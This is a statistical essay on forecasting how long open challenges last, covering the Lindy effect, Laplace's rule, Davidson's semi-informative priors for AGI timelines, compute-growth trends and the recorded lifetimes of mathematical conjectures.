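Pierre-Simon Laplace analysed a problem of this kind in 1814. An urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. The first n draws are all white. If x is the fraction of black balls, the chance of this is (1 − x)^n. Laplace treated every x between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, and the average of (1 − x)^n over that range is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 white balls in a row is 1/(n + 2) by the same calculation. Dividing the second number by the first gives Laplace's rule of succession, that after n white balls the next is white with probability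 (n + 1)/(n + 2) and black with probability 1/(n + 2).

If each year is a draw and a black ball is a solution, a challenge that has been open for 20 years has a 1 in 22 chance of being solved in the next year. The chance that it stays open for at least m more years is 21/(21 + m), which is one half when m = 21. This is almost exactly Gott's result, even though the chance of drawing a black ball is the same in every draw.

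The rule depends on the choice of time unit, especially for new challenges. If each month counts as a draw instead of each year, the 20-year-old challenge's chance of being solved within a year rises only from 4.5% to 4.7%, but a brand-new challenge's chance rises from 50% to 92%. This is because assuming all monthly probabilities are equally likely gives much more weight to very high yearly probabilities than assuming all yearly probabilities are equally likely. Twenty years of failure mostly outweigh this assumption, but a new challenge has no such evidence.

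Ord avoids the choice of unit by working in continuous time. He supposes that the hazard rate k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum K. Averaging the exponential curves exp(−kt) over that range gives

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt).

When Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and the curve approaches 1/(Kt), a Pareto curve with an exponent of 1. The forecaster's average hazard rate approaches 1/t, and the median remaining lifetime approaches the challenge's current age. The rate falls because each year without a solution is evidence against the higher values of k, not because the challenge itself has changed. Ord finds that a broad Lindy effect can arise in this way even if the hazard grows as a power of time.

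A hazard of zero means the challenge is impossible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a hazard of zero and a 90% chance to a hazard of 0.1 a year. After 22 years without a solution, the two possibilities are equally likely, and after 40 years the chance that the challenge is impossible is 86%. That figure depends heavily on how certain the forecaster is about the hazard of a solvable challenge. If the forecaster instead splits the 90% evenly between hazards of 0.1 and 0.01 a year, the chance of impossibility after 40 years is only 24%, because a challenge that is merely very hard would probably still be unsolved too.

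### The gamma mixture

Survival analysts often describe a spread of hazard rates with a gamma distribution because it keeps the algebra simple. *The Lindy Effect*, a blog post by Dorsch (2026), uses it to describe uncertainty about a single hazard rate λ. The probability density of λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ), where b is measured in years. The mean rate is a/b, and a larger a concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean.

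The probability that a challenge with rate λ is still open at age t is exp(−λt). Multiplying this by the density turns exp(−bλ) into exp(−(b + t)λ) and changes nothing else. A forecaster who learns that the challenge has stayed open for t years therefore still has a gamma distribution for λ, with b + t in place of b. The average hazard falls from a/b to a/(b + t). Integrating over all values of λ gives the survival function

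S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a.

The median remaining lifetime m is the wait after which S has halved. Setting ((b + t)/(b + t + m))^a equal to 1/2 and solving for m gives

m = (b + t)(2^(1/a) − 1).

With a = 1 and b = 10 years, the median remaining lifetime is 10 + t years, which is 20 years for a challenge aged 10 and 60 years for one aged 50. The table compares this with wider and narrower spreads of hazard rates. In every column the average hazard for a new challenge is 0.1 a year.

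| Age of the open challenge | No spread | a = 4, b = 40 | a = 1, b = 10 | a = 0.5, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 6.9 years | 7.6 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 10 years | 6.9 years | 9.5 years | 20 years | 45 years |
| 20 years | 6.9 years | 11 years | 30 years | 75 years |
| 50 years | 6.9 years | 17 years | 60 years | 165 years |

The Lindy effect is weak when hazard rates vary little, and the forecast remaining time grows much faster than the age when they vary widely. At ages far greater than b, the curve is close to a Pareto curve with exponent a. The median remaining time then approaches the age if a is 1, and the mean approaches it if a is 2. The claims that the median or mean remaining time equals the age therefore correspond to particular amounts of variation in hazard rates, and the hazard rates of AI challenges may not vary by either amount.

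The formula also works when all challenges have the same unknown hazard rate, but then every open challenge gets the same forecast, whatever its age. The invented record of six challenges had three solutions in 67 years of observation. If a forecaster starts with almost no information (a and b near zero), the record gives a gamma distribution for the hazard rate with a = 3 and b = 67. The median remaining lifetime is then 67 × 0.26, or about 17 years, for each of the three open challenges, which are 6, 15 and 30 years old. If another year passes without a solution, b rises by 3, one year for each open challenge, and all three forecasts lengthen to about 18 years.

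In this model, the oldest challenge has no more expected time left than the youngest, because they share a hazard rate and each year of failure on either is evidence about that rate. Expecting an old challenge to outlast a new one requires believing that their hazard rates differ. Ord makes the related point that we learn little about mortality from one more person reaching a certain age once we have a life table based on millions of deaths.

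The gamma model assumes that λ never changes, and Dorsch warns that it fails when it does, as with an ageing car.

### Observed lifetimes and estimates

Ord distinguishes two forms of the Lindy effect. In the *empirical* effect, challenges that have reached a greater age typically have longer observed remaining lifetimes. In the *epistemic* effect, a forecaster's estimate of the remaining lifetime lengthens as a challenge gets older. The mathematics is the same for both, and the two always occur together for a forecaster who knows the true distribution of lifetimes. If the forecaster does not know it, one can occur without the other. For example, the longer a sample of an unidentified radioactive isotope goes without a decay, the longer a physicist should expect its half-life to be, but a record of many decays of that isotope would show a constant hazard and so no empirical effect.

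One simple way to test for the empirical effect, used by ecologists, is to plot the logarithm of survival against age. The plot is a straight line if the hazard is constant and flattens out if the hazard falls.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports a test of this kind on facts in knowledge graphs (databases of linked statements), where a fact's lifetime ends when a newer fact supersedes it. Older facts were less likely to be superseded, as the Lindy effect predicts. A log-normal distribution, whose hazard rises to a peak before it falls, fitted the lifetimes better than a Weibull distribution, but the hazard was falling over most of the observed ages in every group. The paper attributes the better fit to a mixture of Weibull lifetimes with different time scales. The evidence for a falling hazard is therefore stronger than the evidence about its cause. A new AI challenge may likewise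 become more likely to be solved for a while as researchers hear of it, and records that cover only those years would show the opposite of a Lindy effect.

A single completed lifetime cannot test the Lindy effect. The post *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* applies the rule to the wheeled huts that swimmers used for about 185 years, from 1735 to the early 1920s. It counts a forecast as correct if the predicted total lifespan is within 25% of the true one. Forecasts of twice the current age met this standard only between 1805 and 1851, a quarter of the time, and the post concludes that the Lindy effect is usually wrong. But the success rate would be the same for any object, however long it lasted, as with Gott's 95% interval for machine chess.

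An estimate that grows with age is harder to refute. Suppose a forecaster using a = 1 and b = 10 gives a 50-year-old challenge a median of 60 more years, and someone solves it a year later. Under the model, that had a 1.6% chance, so the result is surprising, but it does not show that the forecaster reasoned badly from the prior. Ord thinks the better question is which combinations of priors, models and evidence produce the effect. The prior can be tested by applying it to a whole set of challenges. With a = 1 and b = 10, half of them should be solved within 10 years of being stated and three quarters within 30, which can be checked against a dated record.

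The result may depend on how broadly the forecaster defines the set. Taleb holds that the Lindy effect applies at every level, to each type of car as well as to cars in general. Ord counters that radioactive isotopes show the effect as a group, although no single isotope does. Similarly, a list that mixes board games, mathematical conjectures and language tests could show a strong Lindy effect even if none of the three groups does by itself. In that case, a forecaster who already knew how long conjectures stay unsolved would learn little from the age of a particular one.

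## What rising compute and effort do to the hazard rate

Gott's rule, Laplace's rule and the gamma mixture all treat one year of failure like any other. If a challenge from 1976 is still open in 2026, each of those 50 years lowers the forecaster's estimate of the hazard rate. The usual objection is that the years are not alike. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses an estimate that the price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. The number of AI researchers grew too. Failure on a 1976 computer is weak evidence about what a 2026 computer can do. If every year brings more people and machines to a challenge, its hazard rate should rise with age, and an old challenge might be close to a solution.

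### Hazards that rise as a power of time

A rising hazard does not by itself remove the Lindy effect. Ord supposes that the hazard at age t is kt^β, where β sets how fast it rises and k is an unknown scale, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum K. With β = 1, a challenge aged 20 has twice the hazard it had at age 10. For a known k this is the Weibull model with a shape parameter of β + 1. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

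S(t) = (β + 1)(1 − exp(−Kt^(β+1)/(β + 1))) / (Kt^(β+1)).

At large ages the exponential term is negligible and S(t) falls in proportion to 1/t^(β+1), which is a Pareto curve with exponent β + 1. The median remaining lifetime is therefore

age × (2^(1/(β+1)) − 1).

With β = 0, the median remaining time equals the challenge's age, as in Gott's rule. It is 0.41 of the age for β = 1 and 0.26 for β = 2, so a 20-year-old challenge has a median of 8.3 or 5.2 years left, respectively.

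The forecast is shorter than Gott's but still lengthens as the challenge gets older, even though the hazard rises over time for every possible k. As with a constant unknown hazard, each year without a solution is evidence that k is small, so the forecaster's average hazard, (β + 1)/t, falls with age. If the forecaster knew k, the median remaining lifetime would shrink with age, as in the Weibull model with a shape parameter above 1.

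Ord finds that if the hazard rate grows exponentially or faster, the survival curve loses its heavy tail and the Lindy effect disappears. He suggests this as a reason human lifespans don't show the effect, since adult death rates rise exponentially with age.

### One doubling of effort

Exponential growth is the relevant case for AI, and it is possible to work out what replaces the Lindy effect. Suppose the effort spent on a challenge each year grows as exp(gt), and each unit of effort has the same unknown chance k of solving it. The hazard is k exp(gt). The *cumulative effort* since someone stated the challenge is E(t) = (exp(gt) − 1)/g, and the cumulative hazard is kE(t). Averaging over k as before gives

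S(t) = (1 − exp(−K·E(t))) / (K·E(t)).

This is Ord's formula for a constant unknown hazard, with cumulative effort in place of time. Once E is large, S is close to 1/(K·E), so the probability that the challenge is still open halves each time cumulative effort doubles. If D is the doubling time of yearly effort, ln 2/g, the median remaining lifetime is

D × log₂(2 − 2^(−t/D)).

This is close to the challenge's age when the challenge is much younger than D, and close to D once the challenge is several doubling times old.

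The Lindy rule still holds when applied to effort instead of time, so the challenge will probably need as much effort again as it has already had. Ord mentions that the effect can apply to quantities other than time, such as an album's past and future sales. If yearly effort is constant, doubling the cumulative effort takes as many years as the challenge's current age. If yearly effort grows in proportion to age, cumulative effort grows as the square of the age, and doubling it takes another 0.41 times the current age, which is Ord's result for β = 1. The table gives the median remaining lifetime under each pattern of growth.

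| Age of the open challenge | Constant effort | Effort proportional to age | Effort doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 4.1 years | 4.0 years |
| 20 years | 20 years | 8.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 40 years | 40 years | 16.6 years | 5.0 years |

Age drops out in the last column because most of the effort ever spent is recent. If two challenges receive the same effort each year, and that effort doubles every five years, a 40-year-old challenge has received only 6% more in total than a 20-year-old one.

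### Five months for every old challenge

Computation has grown faster than any other kind of effort and is the best measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. According to Epoch AI, training computation for AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

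If a challenge's hazard is proportional to this computation, any challenge more than about a year and a half old has a median remaining lifetime of roughly five months. Gott's 95% interval, applied to effort, runs from six days to 2.3 years. A benchmark from 2024 and a conjecture from the nineteenth century get the same forecast, an 80% chance of being solved within a year.

The rule can't be right. Frontier training computation has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, so the rule implies that only about one in 10,000 of the challenges open then should still be open. Far more than that remain open in mathematics alone, including the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. If four fifths of open problems were solved each year, the pattern would be obvious within months on any dated list, such as the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

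A forecaster who was unsure which rule to use would soon drop the effort rule if a challenge stayed open. Suppose they give equal weight to the effort rule and to Gott's rule for a 20-year-old challenge. The effort rule gives a 20% chance that the challenge will still be open a year later, and Gott's rule gives 95%. If it is still open then, the weight on the effort rule falls from 50% to 17%, and if it is still open after a second year, the weight falls to 4%.

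The error is probably the assumption that every unit of computation has the same chance of producing a solution. Developers do not aim their training runs at a particular conjecture, and a run ten times larger is not ten independent attempts at it. If returns diminish, S might fall as 1/E^0.1 instead of 1/E. The chance of a solution would then be 6.7% per doubling of effort, and the median remaining lifetime would be ten doublings, or a little over four years. Nothing in the derivation favours an exponent of 1 over 0.1.

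### Counting percentage increases

Davidson built his forecasts around this uncertainty. He estimated the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, defining AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. To keep the estimate simple, he ignored everything about how AI works. He imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded the field, and who learned only two things each year: the field's inputs and that AGI had not arrived.

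By 2020 this forecaster has counted 64 failed years, so Laplace's rule gives a 65/81, or 80%, chance of 16 more and a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought 20% was far too high because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within their first ten.

His replacement has four inputs. The *first-trial probability*, written 1/N, is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The *number of virtual successes*, v, controls how slowly the forecaster loses confidence. The other two inputs are a starting date and a definition of a trial. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

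1/(N + n/v).

This is the average hazard a/(b + t) of the gamma mixture, where a = v and b = vN. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1. Davidson preferred N = 300 and v = 1 with one trial a year, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

A trial could also be defined as a quantity of work. Davidson rejected the obvious version, in which each researcher-year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the number of researchers grew exponentially, a forecaster using that definition would consider success in the following year just as likely after 1,000 or a million failed years as before them. As in the doubling-time result above, the hazard becomes constant in the limit. Davidson also thought it unreasonable for this version to concentrate so much probability in one short period, given how little anyone knows about the difficulty of AGI.

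He instead defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. The argument for this uses an economic model by Charles Jones, in which the level of technology A rises at a rate proportional to the number of researchers times A^φ. The exponent φ describes whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. If φ is less than 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is total researcher-years. A 1% increase in R then always raises A by the same percentage, which is about 2% if φ = 0.5. Jones's evidence for φ < 1 was that the number of researchers grew exponentially over the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly constant percentage rate.

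Davidson then assumed, on his own judgement, that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He thought that impressive breakthroughs do not become more frequent with each further 1% of progress, and his uncertainty about the difficulty of AGI spanned several orders of magnitude.

If the number of researchers grows at a steady exponential rate, each year contains the same number of trials. The forecast again depends on the challenge's age, as it did under Laplace's rule, and the growth rate only changes the number of trials per year. Davidson used 4.3% a year as the normal rate, which was the average growth in American research staff between 1930 and 2014, and 11% as the rate for AI, so a year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years without AGI then count as about 159 and the next 16 as about 40, which raises the probability of AGI by 2036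 from 4% to 8%.

The third kind of trial was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. To compare computation with research, Davidson used an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a fixed level of performance 44-fold in seven years, or 5.5 doublings. Total researcher-years had doubled about once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. That gave a probability of 7% if the largest run in 2036 cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Three other models, based on the computation done by the human brain or by evolution, gave higher figures. His central estimate for trials in computation was 15%.

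Davidson combined the three definitions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got an overall estimate of 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. One input to this 2021 estimate is already out of date. His cautious scenario had the largest training run growing about 2,200-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and 2036. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,700 times GPT-3's, so most of the growth he had allowed for 16 years took about five. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

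### The first-trial probability

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's method, notes that the method "leans very heavily on the first-trial probability", which comes from a subjective choice of comparable cases. Davidson agrees that this input matters more than any other. The table shows how much it matters for one-year trials and v = 1.

| First-trial probability | Chance of success in the first 16 years | Chance of success in the next 16 years after 64 failures |
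|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but barely change the forecast of someone who started at 1/1000. Davidson concludes that failure so far cannot justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036. Anyone with a much lower figure must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

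Davidson narrowed the first-trial probability to between 1/1000 and 1/100 by looking at what happened to other ambitious projects, including technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. A different selection would give a different answer. He also admits that his judgements might not change much if the milestone were slightly easier or harder. This is a serious weakness for anyone applying the method to a particular benchmark or conjecture, because they need to know how difficult that challenge is.

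The method also assumes that the chance per trial is constant. Davidson tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. The chance of success is then very low at first, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades the results were within a factor of two of his simpler model, because by then the forecaster doesn't know whether one step is left or many. Knowing how many steps are left changes the estimate much more. If two independent steps remain and each has gone unsolved despite 64 years of work, the 20% from Laplace's rule becomes 4%, and if three remain it becomes 0.8%. Steps in AI research are unlikely to be fully independent, since one new method often solves several problems at once.

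### Distance and speed

Davidson says his framework is not useful when people can measure a project's progress. His example is the number of transistors on a chip. To forecast when it will pass a given figure, people measure the current number and extrapolate the trend, rather than counting the years in which it has not passed that figure.

The same approach gives a *threshold model* of AI challenges. A challenge has a difficulty on some scale of capability, and a machine solves it when measured capability reaches that level. The remaining lifetime is

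(difficulty − present capability) / speed.

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results in its Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, a challenge 28 points above the best model should be solved in two years, whether it is two years old or 60.

The difficulty of a challenge is usually uncertain. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the 70 points above the present frontier, and the frontier rises 14 points a year. The challenge's median remaining lifetime is then 2.5 years. If two years pass without a solution, the frontier has risen 28 points and 42 remain, so the median falls to 1.5 years. Each year without a solution shortens the expected wait, which is the reverse of the Lindy effect.

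One of Davidson's computation models assumes that AGI will almost certainly need more than 10²¹ operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks, and will probably need fewer than 10⁴¹, an estimate of the computation performed by all nervous systems during evolution. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude in between and keeps 20% for anything higher. The first tenfold increase therefore has a 4% chance of producing AGI. If ten tenfold increases fail, the next has a 6.7% chance, and if 19 fail, the next has a 17% chance. This model gave Davidson a 15% probability of AGI by 2036 with cautious spending and 29% with high spending, his highest figures under either assumption.

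The hazard rises because of the upper limit on the capability needed to solve the challenge. Without a reason to expect such a limit, the forecaster must again guess the scale of the difficulty, and failure again suggests that the challenge is harder than expected. Benchmarks often show how far a model is from passing, since one that scores 60% is nearer than one that scores 20%, but a conjecture gives no partial score. Someone who places an open conjecture 28 points above the frontier is guessing, and a precise estimate of how fast capability is rising doesn't improve that guess.

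### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Training computation has been multiplying by five each year while Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen in a straight line. Equal percentage increases in computation have therefore gone with roughly equal gains on the index, currently about six points per doubling. This fits Davidson's method, which counts each fixed percentage increase in computation as a trial, better than the rule that every unit of computation counts equally. The evidence is limited because whether the line is straight depends partly on how Epoch AI scaled the index.

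The same data show the risk of extrapolating the speed of progress. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improved by six points a year, less than half the present rate, although it reports a single growth rate for training computation since 2020. A forecaster using six points a year would have expected a 28-point gap to take 4.7 years to close, instead of two. The extra speed came from a new way of building models, which would not have shown up in a measure of computation. Davidson's trials, which are measured in researcher-years, might capture some of it, but only on average over many years.

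Neither trend shows whether machines solve open challenges in order of difficulty, regardless of age. Testing that would require rating the difficulty of a fixed set of challenges in advance and then recording which ones machines solve. If the threshold model is right, machines should solve old and new challenges with the same rating at about the same time.

### If computation grows more slowly

There are several reasons to expect the fivefold growth to slow. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomic, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). They could compensate by using more chips at once.

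A second limit is the supply of chips. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories have been expanding faster than the world's total computing capacity, and that once they hold a large share of it, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The slowest plausible growth, short of a halt, is probably what cheaper chips alone would provide, and chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023.

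The table shows how each growth rate would change the forecasts. The last column assumes that the index keeps gaining about six points each time computation doubles.

| Growth in training computation | Cause | Median remaining lifetime of an old challenge, if effort must double | Time to close a 28-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | Present trend | 5.2 months | 2 years |
| 3.6 times | Runs stop getting longer | 6.5 months | 2.5 years |
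| 2.5 times | Laboratories grow only as fast as chip sales | 9 months | 3.5 years |
| 1.49 times | Spending stops growing | 1.7 years | 8 years |

If yearly computation stopped growing, the Lindy effect would return under the effort rule, but a challenge's age would count from roughly when growth stopped. With fivefold yearly growth until then, all past computation would equal about seven and a half months of computation at the final rate. The median remaining lifetime of any old challenge would therefore be about seven and a half months on the day growth stopped, 5.6 years five years later, and 10.6 years ten years later. These forecasts would be nearly the same for a conjecture stated in 1859 as for one stated in 2015.

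In Davidson's model, a halt in growth has a more lasting effect, because a constant number of researchers takes longer and longer to increase the total research effort by another 1%. In one case he calculated, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that AGI has been developed is 33% after the 150 years of growth, and rises to only 59% after 1.2 million years.

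In the threshold model, if capability stopped rising, a challenge would stay open indefinitely whether it was just above the final level or far above it. Further years of failure would not help a forecaster tell which, because capability would not be reaching any new levels of difficulty that failure could rule out.

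## How long mathematical conjectures have stayed open

A forecaster who doesn't know how difficult a challenge is needs a starting estimate of how long hard problems stay open. Mathematics has the longest record for this, because mathematicians date their conjectures and usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Bergal suggests that solution times in mathematics could inform a prior for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that the two are similar. The two main estimates of a conjecture's mean lifetime are about 100 and 170 years, but the data are so sparse that they are consistent with either a strong Lindy effect or none.

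### Eighteen solved problems

In December 2010, *New Scientist* published a forecast by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland about the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely in 1971. According to Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), Arbesman and Courtland built a cumulative distribution from the solution times of 18 solved mathematical problems and estimated a roughly 50% chance that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024. If they counted from 1971, about half of the 18 problems must have taken 53 years or less.

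A reader objected on the magazine's website that the method looked only at solved problems, the same error that made lifetimes look too short in the invented record of six challenges. D. Bolton raised a different objection in the magazine in February 2011. A single distribution of waiting times assumes that the process producing solutions stays the same, but over the centuries covered by the data the number of mathematicians has grown, and they have gained computers, the Internet and a larger body of earlier results. If Bolton is right, lifetimes from the nineteenth century are too long to be a good guide to present ones.

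A later study seems to answer Bolton. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and averaged the time from statement to proof by year of proof. They found no significant trend and concluded that mathematicians have worked at a steady pace.

This test could easily miss the change that Bolton describes. If a new technique had doubled the hazard rate of every open conjecture in 1990, mathematicians would have proved twice as many that year, but the average age of those conjectures would not have changed, because they would have come from the same open stock. The average would have fallen only later, as the stock became younger. Counting proofs per year is a better test. Hisano and Sornette found that from 1850 to 2000 the cumulative number of solutions grew by about 3.5% a year and the number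 of conjectures by about 2%. A rising hazard rate could explain the difference, but solutions also grow faster for a while when a list begins with few old conjectures.

### Why long lifetimes are rare in the record

To get a larger sample that included unsolved problems, Hisano and Sornette started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open. They published a version of this work in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* as *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013).

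The number of conjectures in the list triples about every 55 years. Hisano and Sornette note that the world's population has grown at nearly the same rate, 1.8% a year since 1750, and they use population as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If conjectures and mathematicians grow at the same rate, the number of mathematicians per open conjecture stays about the same. The hazard rate of a typical conjecture could then be constant even though total effort was growing exponentially. They acknowledge that population probably understates the growth in mathematicians, so the two growth rates may differ more than these figures suggest.

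This growth also distorts the record of lifetimes. A conjecture that mathematicians solved in 2000 after 200 years dates from 1800, when, at 2% growth, people were stating conjectures at about 1/55 of the rate in 2000. One that they solved in 2000 after 20 years dates from 1980, when the rate was two thirds of the rate in 2000. Long lifetimes are therefore rare in the record partly because there were few conjectures early enough to have them. In Hisano and Sornette's formula,

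recorded share at lifetime τ ∝ exp(−0.02τ) × f(τ),

where f(τ) is the true density of lifetimes. Whatever f is, the recorded share eventually falls by at least 2% a year. A heavy tail, the sign of a strong Lindy effect, would be almost invisible.

The dates in Kang and colleagues' list give a median time to proof of 33 years and a mean of 55. If difficulty had no effect and growth alone made lifetimes 2% less common with each additional year, the median would be 35 years and the mean 50. (This comparison is not in their paper.) The distortion is therefore so strong that we can learn very little about f from solved conjectures alone.

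To recover f, Hisano and Sornette simulated catalogues of conjectures, drawing statement dates from a process growing at 2% a year and lifetimes from a candidate distribution. They adjusted the distribution's parameters until the simulated record resembled the real one. They had first removed every lifetime and age under 20 years, because the list seemed to be missing many short ones, which left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. For the exponential model, the best fit was a hazard of 0.01 a year, or a mean lifetime of 100 years.

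A short calculation that is not in Hisano and Sornette's paper gives nearly the same number. Suppose the stock of open conjectures grows at a yearly rate a, and mathematicians solve a fraction λ of it each year. The total number solved so far is then λ/a times the number still open, and excluding all cases below some minimum age does not change that ratio. With 42 solved, 80 open and a = 0.02, the hazard λ is 0.0105 per year.

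The estimate of 0.01 therefore depends heavily on the growth rate. If the number of conjectures had grown by 1% a year, the same counts would give 0.005. The estimate also depends on the 20-year cut, since the full list of 60 solved and 84 open conjectures would give 0.014.

The constant hazard may also not hold at great ages. If the number of conjectures grows by 2% a year and the hazard is 1% a year, the frequency of recorded lifetimes should fall by 3% with each additional year. Hisano and Sornette report that, after the cut, the lifetimes of solved conjectures and the ages of open ones both follow the 2% line, except for the four longest, which lie above it. Old conjectures might have a hazard well below 1%, as the Lindy effect would predict, or the number of conjectures might have grown more slowly in earlier centuries. The list isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

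### Four curves for the same data

Hisano and Sornette fitted three families of distributions besides the exponential. In the lognormal, the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve, and the hazard rises before it falls. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a fluctuating quantity with a steady upward drift takes to reach a fixed level, so it resembles the threshold model with noise added. Its hazard rises early and then settles near a constant. The Burr type III distribution has a heavy tail and a hazard that falls with age.

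The four distributions fitted about equally well. Those with an exponential tail did slightly better than those with a power-law tail, but the differences were not significant, and Hisano and Sornette chose the exponential because it is the simplest. The table shows the median remaining lifetime under each distribution, calculated from the parameters in their paper, which does not report the medians.

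| Age of the open conjecture | Exponential | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian | Burr type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 69 years | 65 years | 41 years | 104 years |
| 50 years | 69 years | 76 years | 32 years | 215 years |
| 100 years | 69 years | 97 years | 31 years | 388 years |
| 200 years | 69 years | 133 years | 33 years | 721 years |

For a conjecture that has been open for a century, the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 12. The Burr column shows a stronger Lindy effect than Gott's rule, and its median approaches three times the conjecture's age. The inverse Gaussian column shows no lasting Lindy effect.

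The four curves fit equally well because the data are sparse where the curves differ most. Growth in the number of conjectures multiplies all four by the same falling factor, and the 20-year cut removes the early part, where their hazards also differ greatly. At 2% growth, only about three of the remaining 122 conjectures would be more than 200 years old. Half a dozen solved conjectures still depart clearly from the exponential model, which Hisano and Sornette call "not the whole story".

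### Half-lives of 69 and 117 years

In 2014, AI Impacts compiled the conjectures for Bergal's study, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fits the Kaplan–Meier curve for the list.

A half-life is ln 2 divided by the hazard rate, so a half-life of 117 years corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.0059 a year and a mean lifetime of 169 years. Hisano and Sornette's rate of 0.01 a year corresponds to a half-life of 69 years. A conjecture's chance of being solved within a decade is 6% at the first rate and 10% at the second.

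The two estimates differ by 40%, more likely because of how the studies fitted the curve than because of chance alone or differences between their lists. With 42 solutions, the standard error of Hisano and Sornette's rate is about 15%. Both studies drew on Wikipedia, so their lists probably overlap a good deal.

Bergal fitted the exponential to the Kaplan–Meier curve with a spreadsheet function that draws a straight line through the logarithms of its points. This gives every point equal weight, even though a point at 400 years may represent only a handful of conjectures and one at 30 years nearly the whole list. Bergal had to leave out the last point, at 750 years, because the longest-lasting conjecture in the list has been solved, which brings the curve to zero, and zero has no logarithm. Hisano and Sornette instead treated the longest lifetimes as exceptions and fitted the bulk of the data.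 If the hazard falls with age, giving more weight to the oldest conjectures lowers the fitted rate, which is consistent with Bergal's rate being the lower one.

Another possible cause is that the lists omit quickly solved conjectures. Suppose the true half-life is 69 years, but nobody records a conjecture unless it stays open for at least 20. A Kaplan–Meier curve that counts every conjecture from its statement would then be flat for 20 years and have a median of 89. Counting each conjecture only from age 20 would correct this, and Hisano and Sornette's comparison of solved with open conjectures above the cut avoids the problem.

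If either exponential fit were exactly right, the Riemann hypothesis would have the same median remaining lifetime as a conjecture made last year. But an approximate exponential fit is also compatible with a moderate Lindy effect. For example, a gamma mixture with a = 4 and b = 400 years also has an average hazard of 0.01 per year for a new conjecture. Under the mixture, 41% of conjectures are still open after 100 years, compared with 37% under the exponential, a difference that could easily go undetected in a list of this size. The mixture's median remaining lifetime, however, grows from 76 years for a new conjecture to 114 years for a 200-year-old one.

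### When the constant rate and Gott's rule disagree

*Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton and Regan, 2019) notes that the constant rate of 0.01 a year conflicts with Gott's argument. By Gott's rule, a conjecture that has been open for 87 years has a 75% chance of staying open for at least 29 more. At the constant rate the chance is 0.99²⁹, or just under 75%, but it stays the same as the conjecture ages, while Gott's estimate rises. The conflict affects many conjectures, since about 42% would still be open after 87 years at the constant rate.

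The median forecasts from Gott's rule and the constant rate cross when a conjecture has been open for 69 years, and their forecasts for the next year cross at 100 years. Gott's rule gives the more optimistic forecast of a solution only below those ages.

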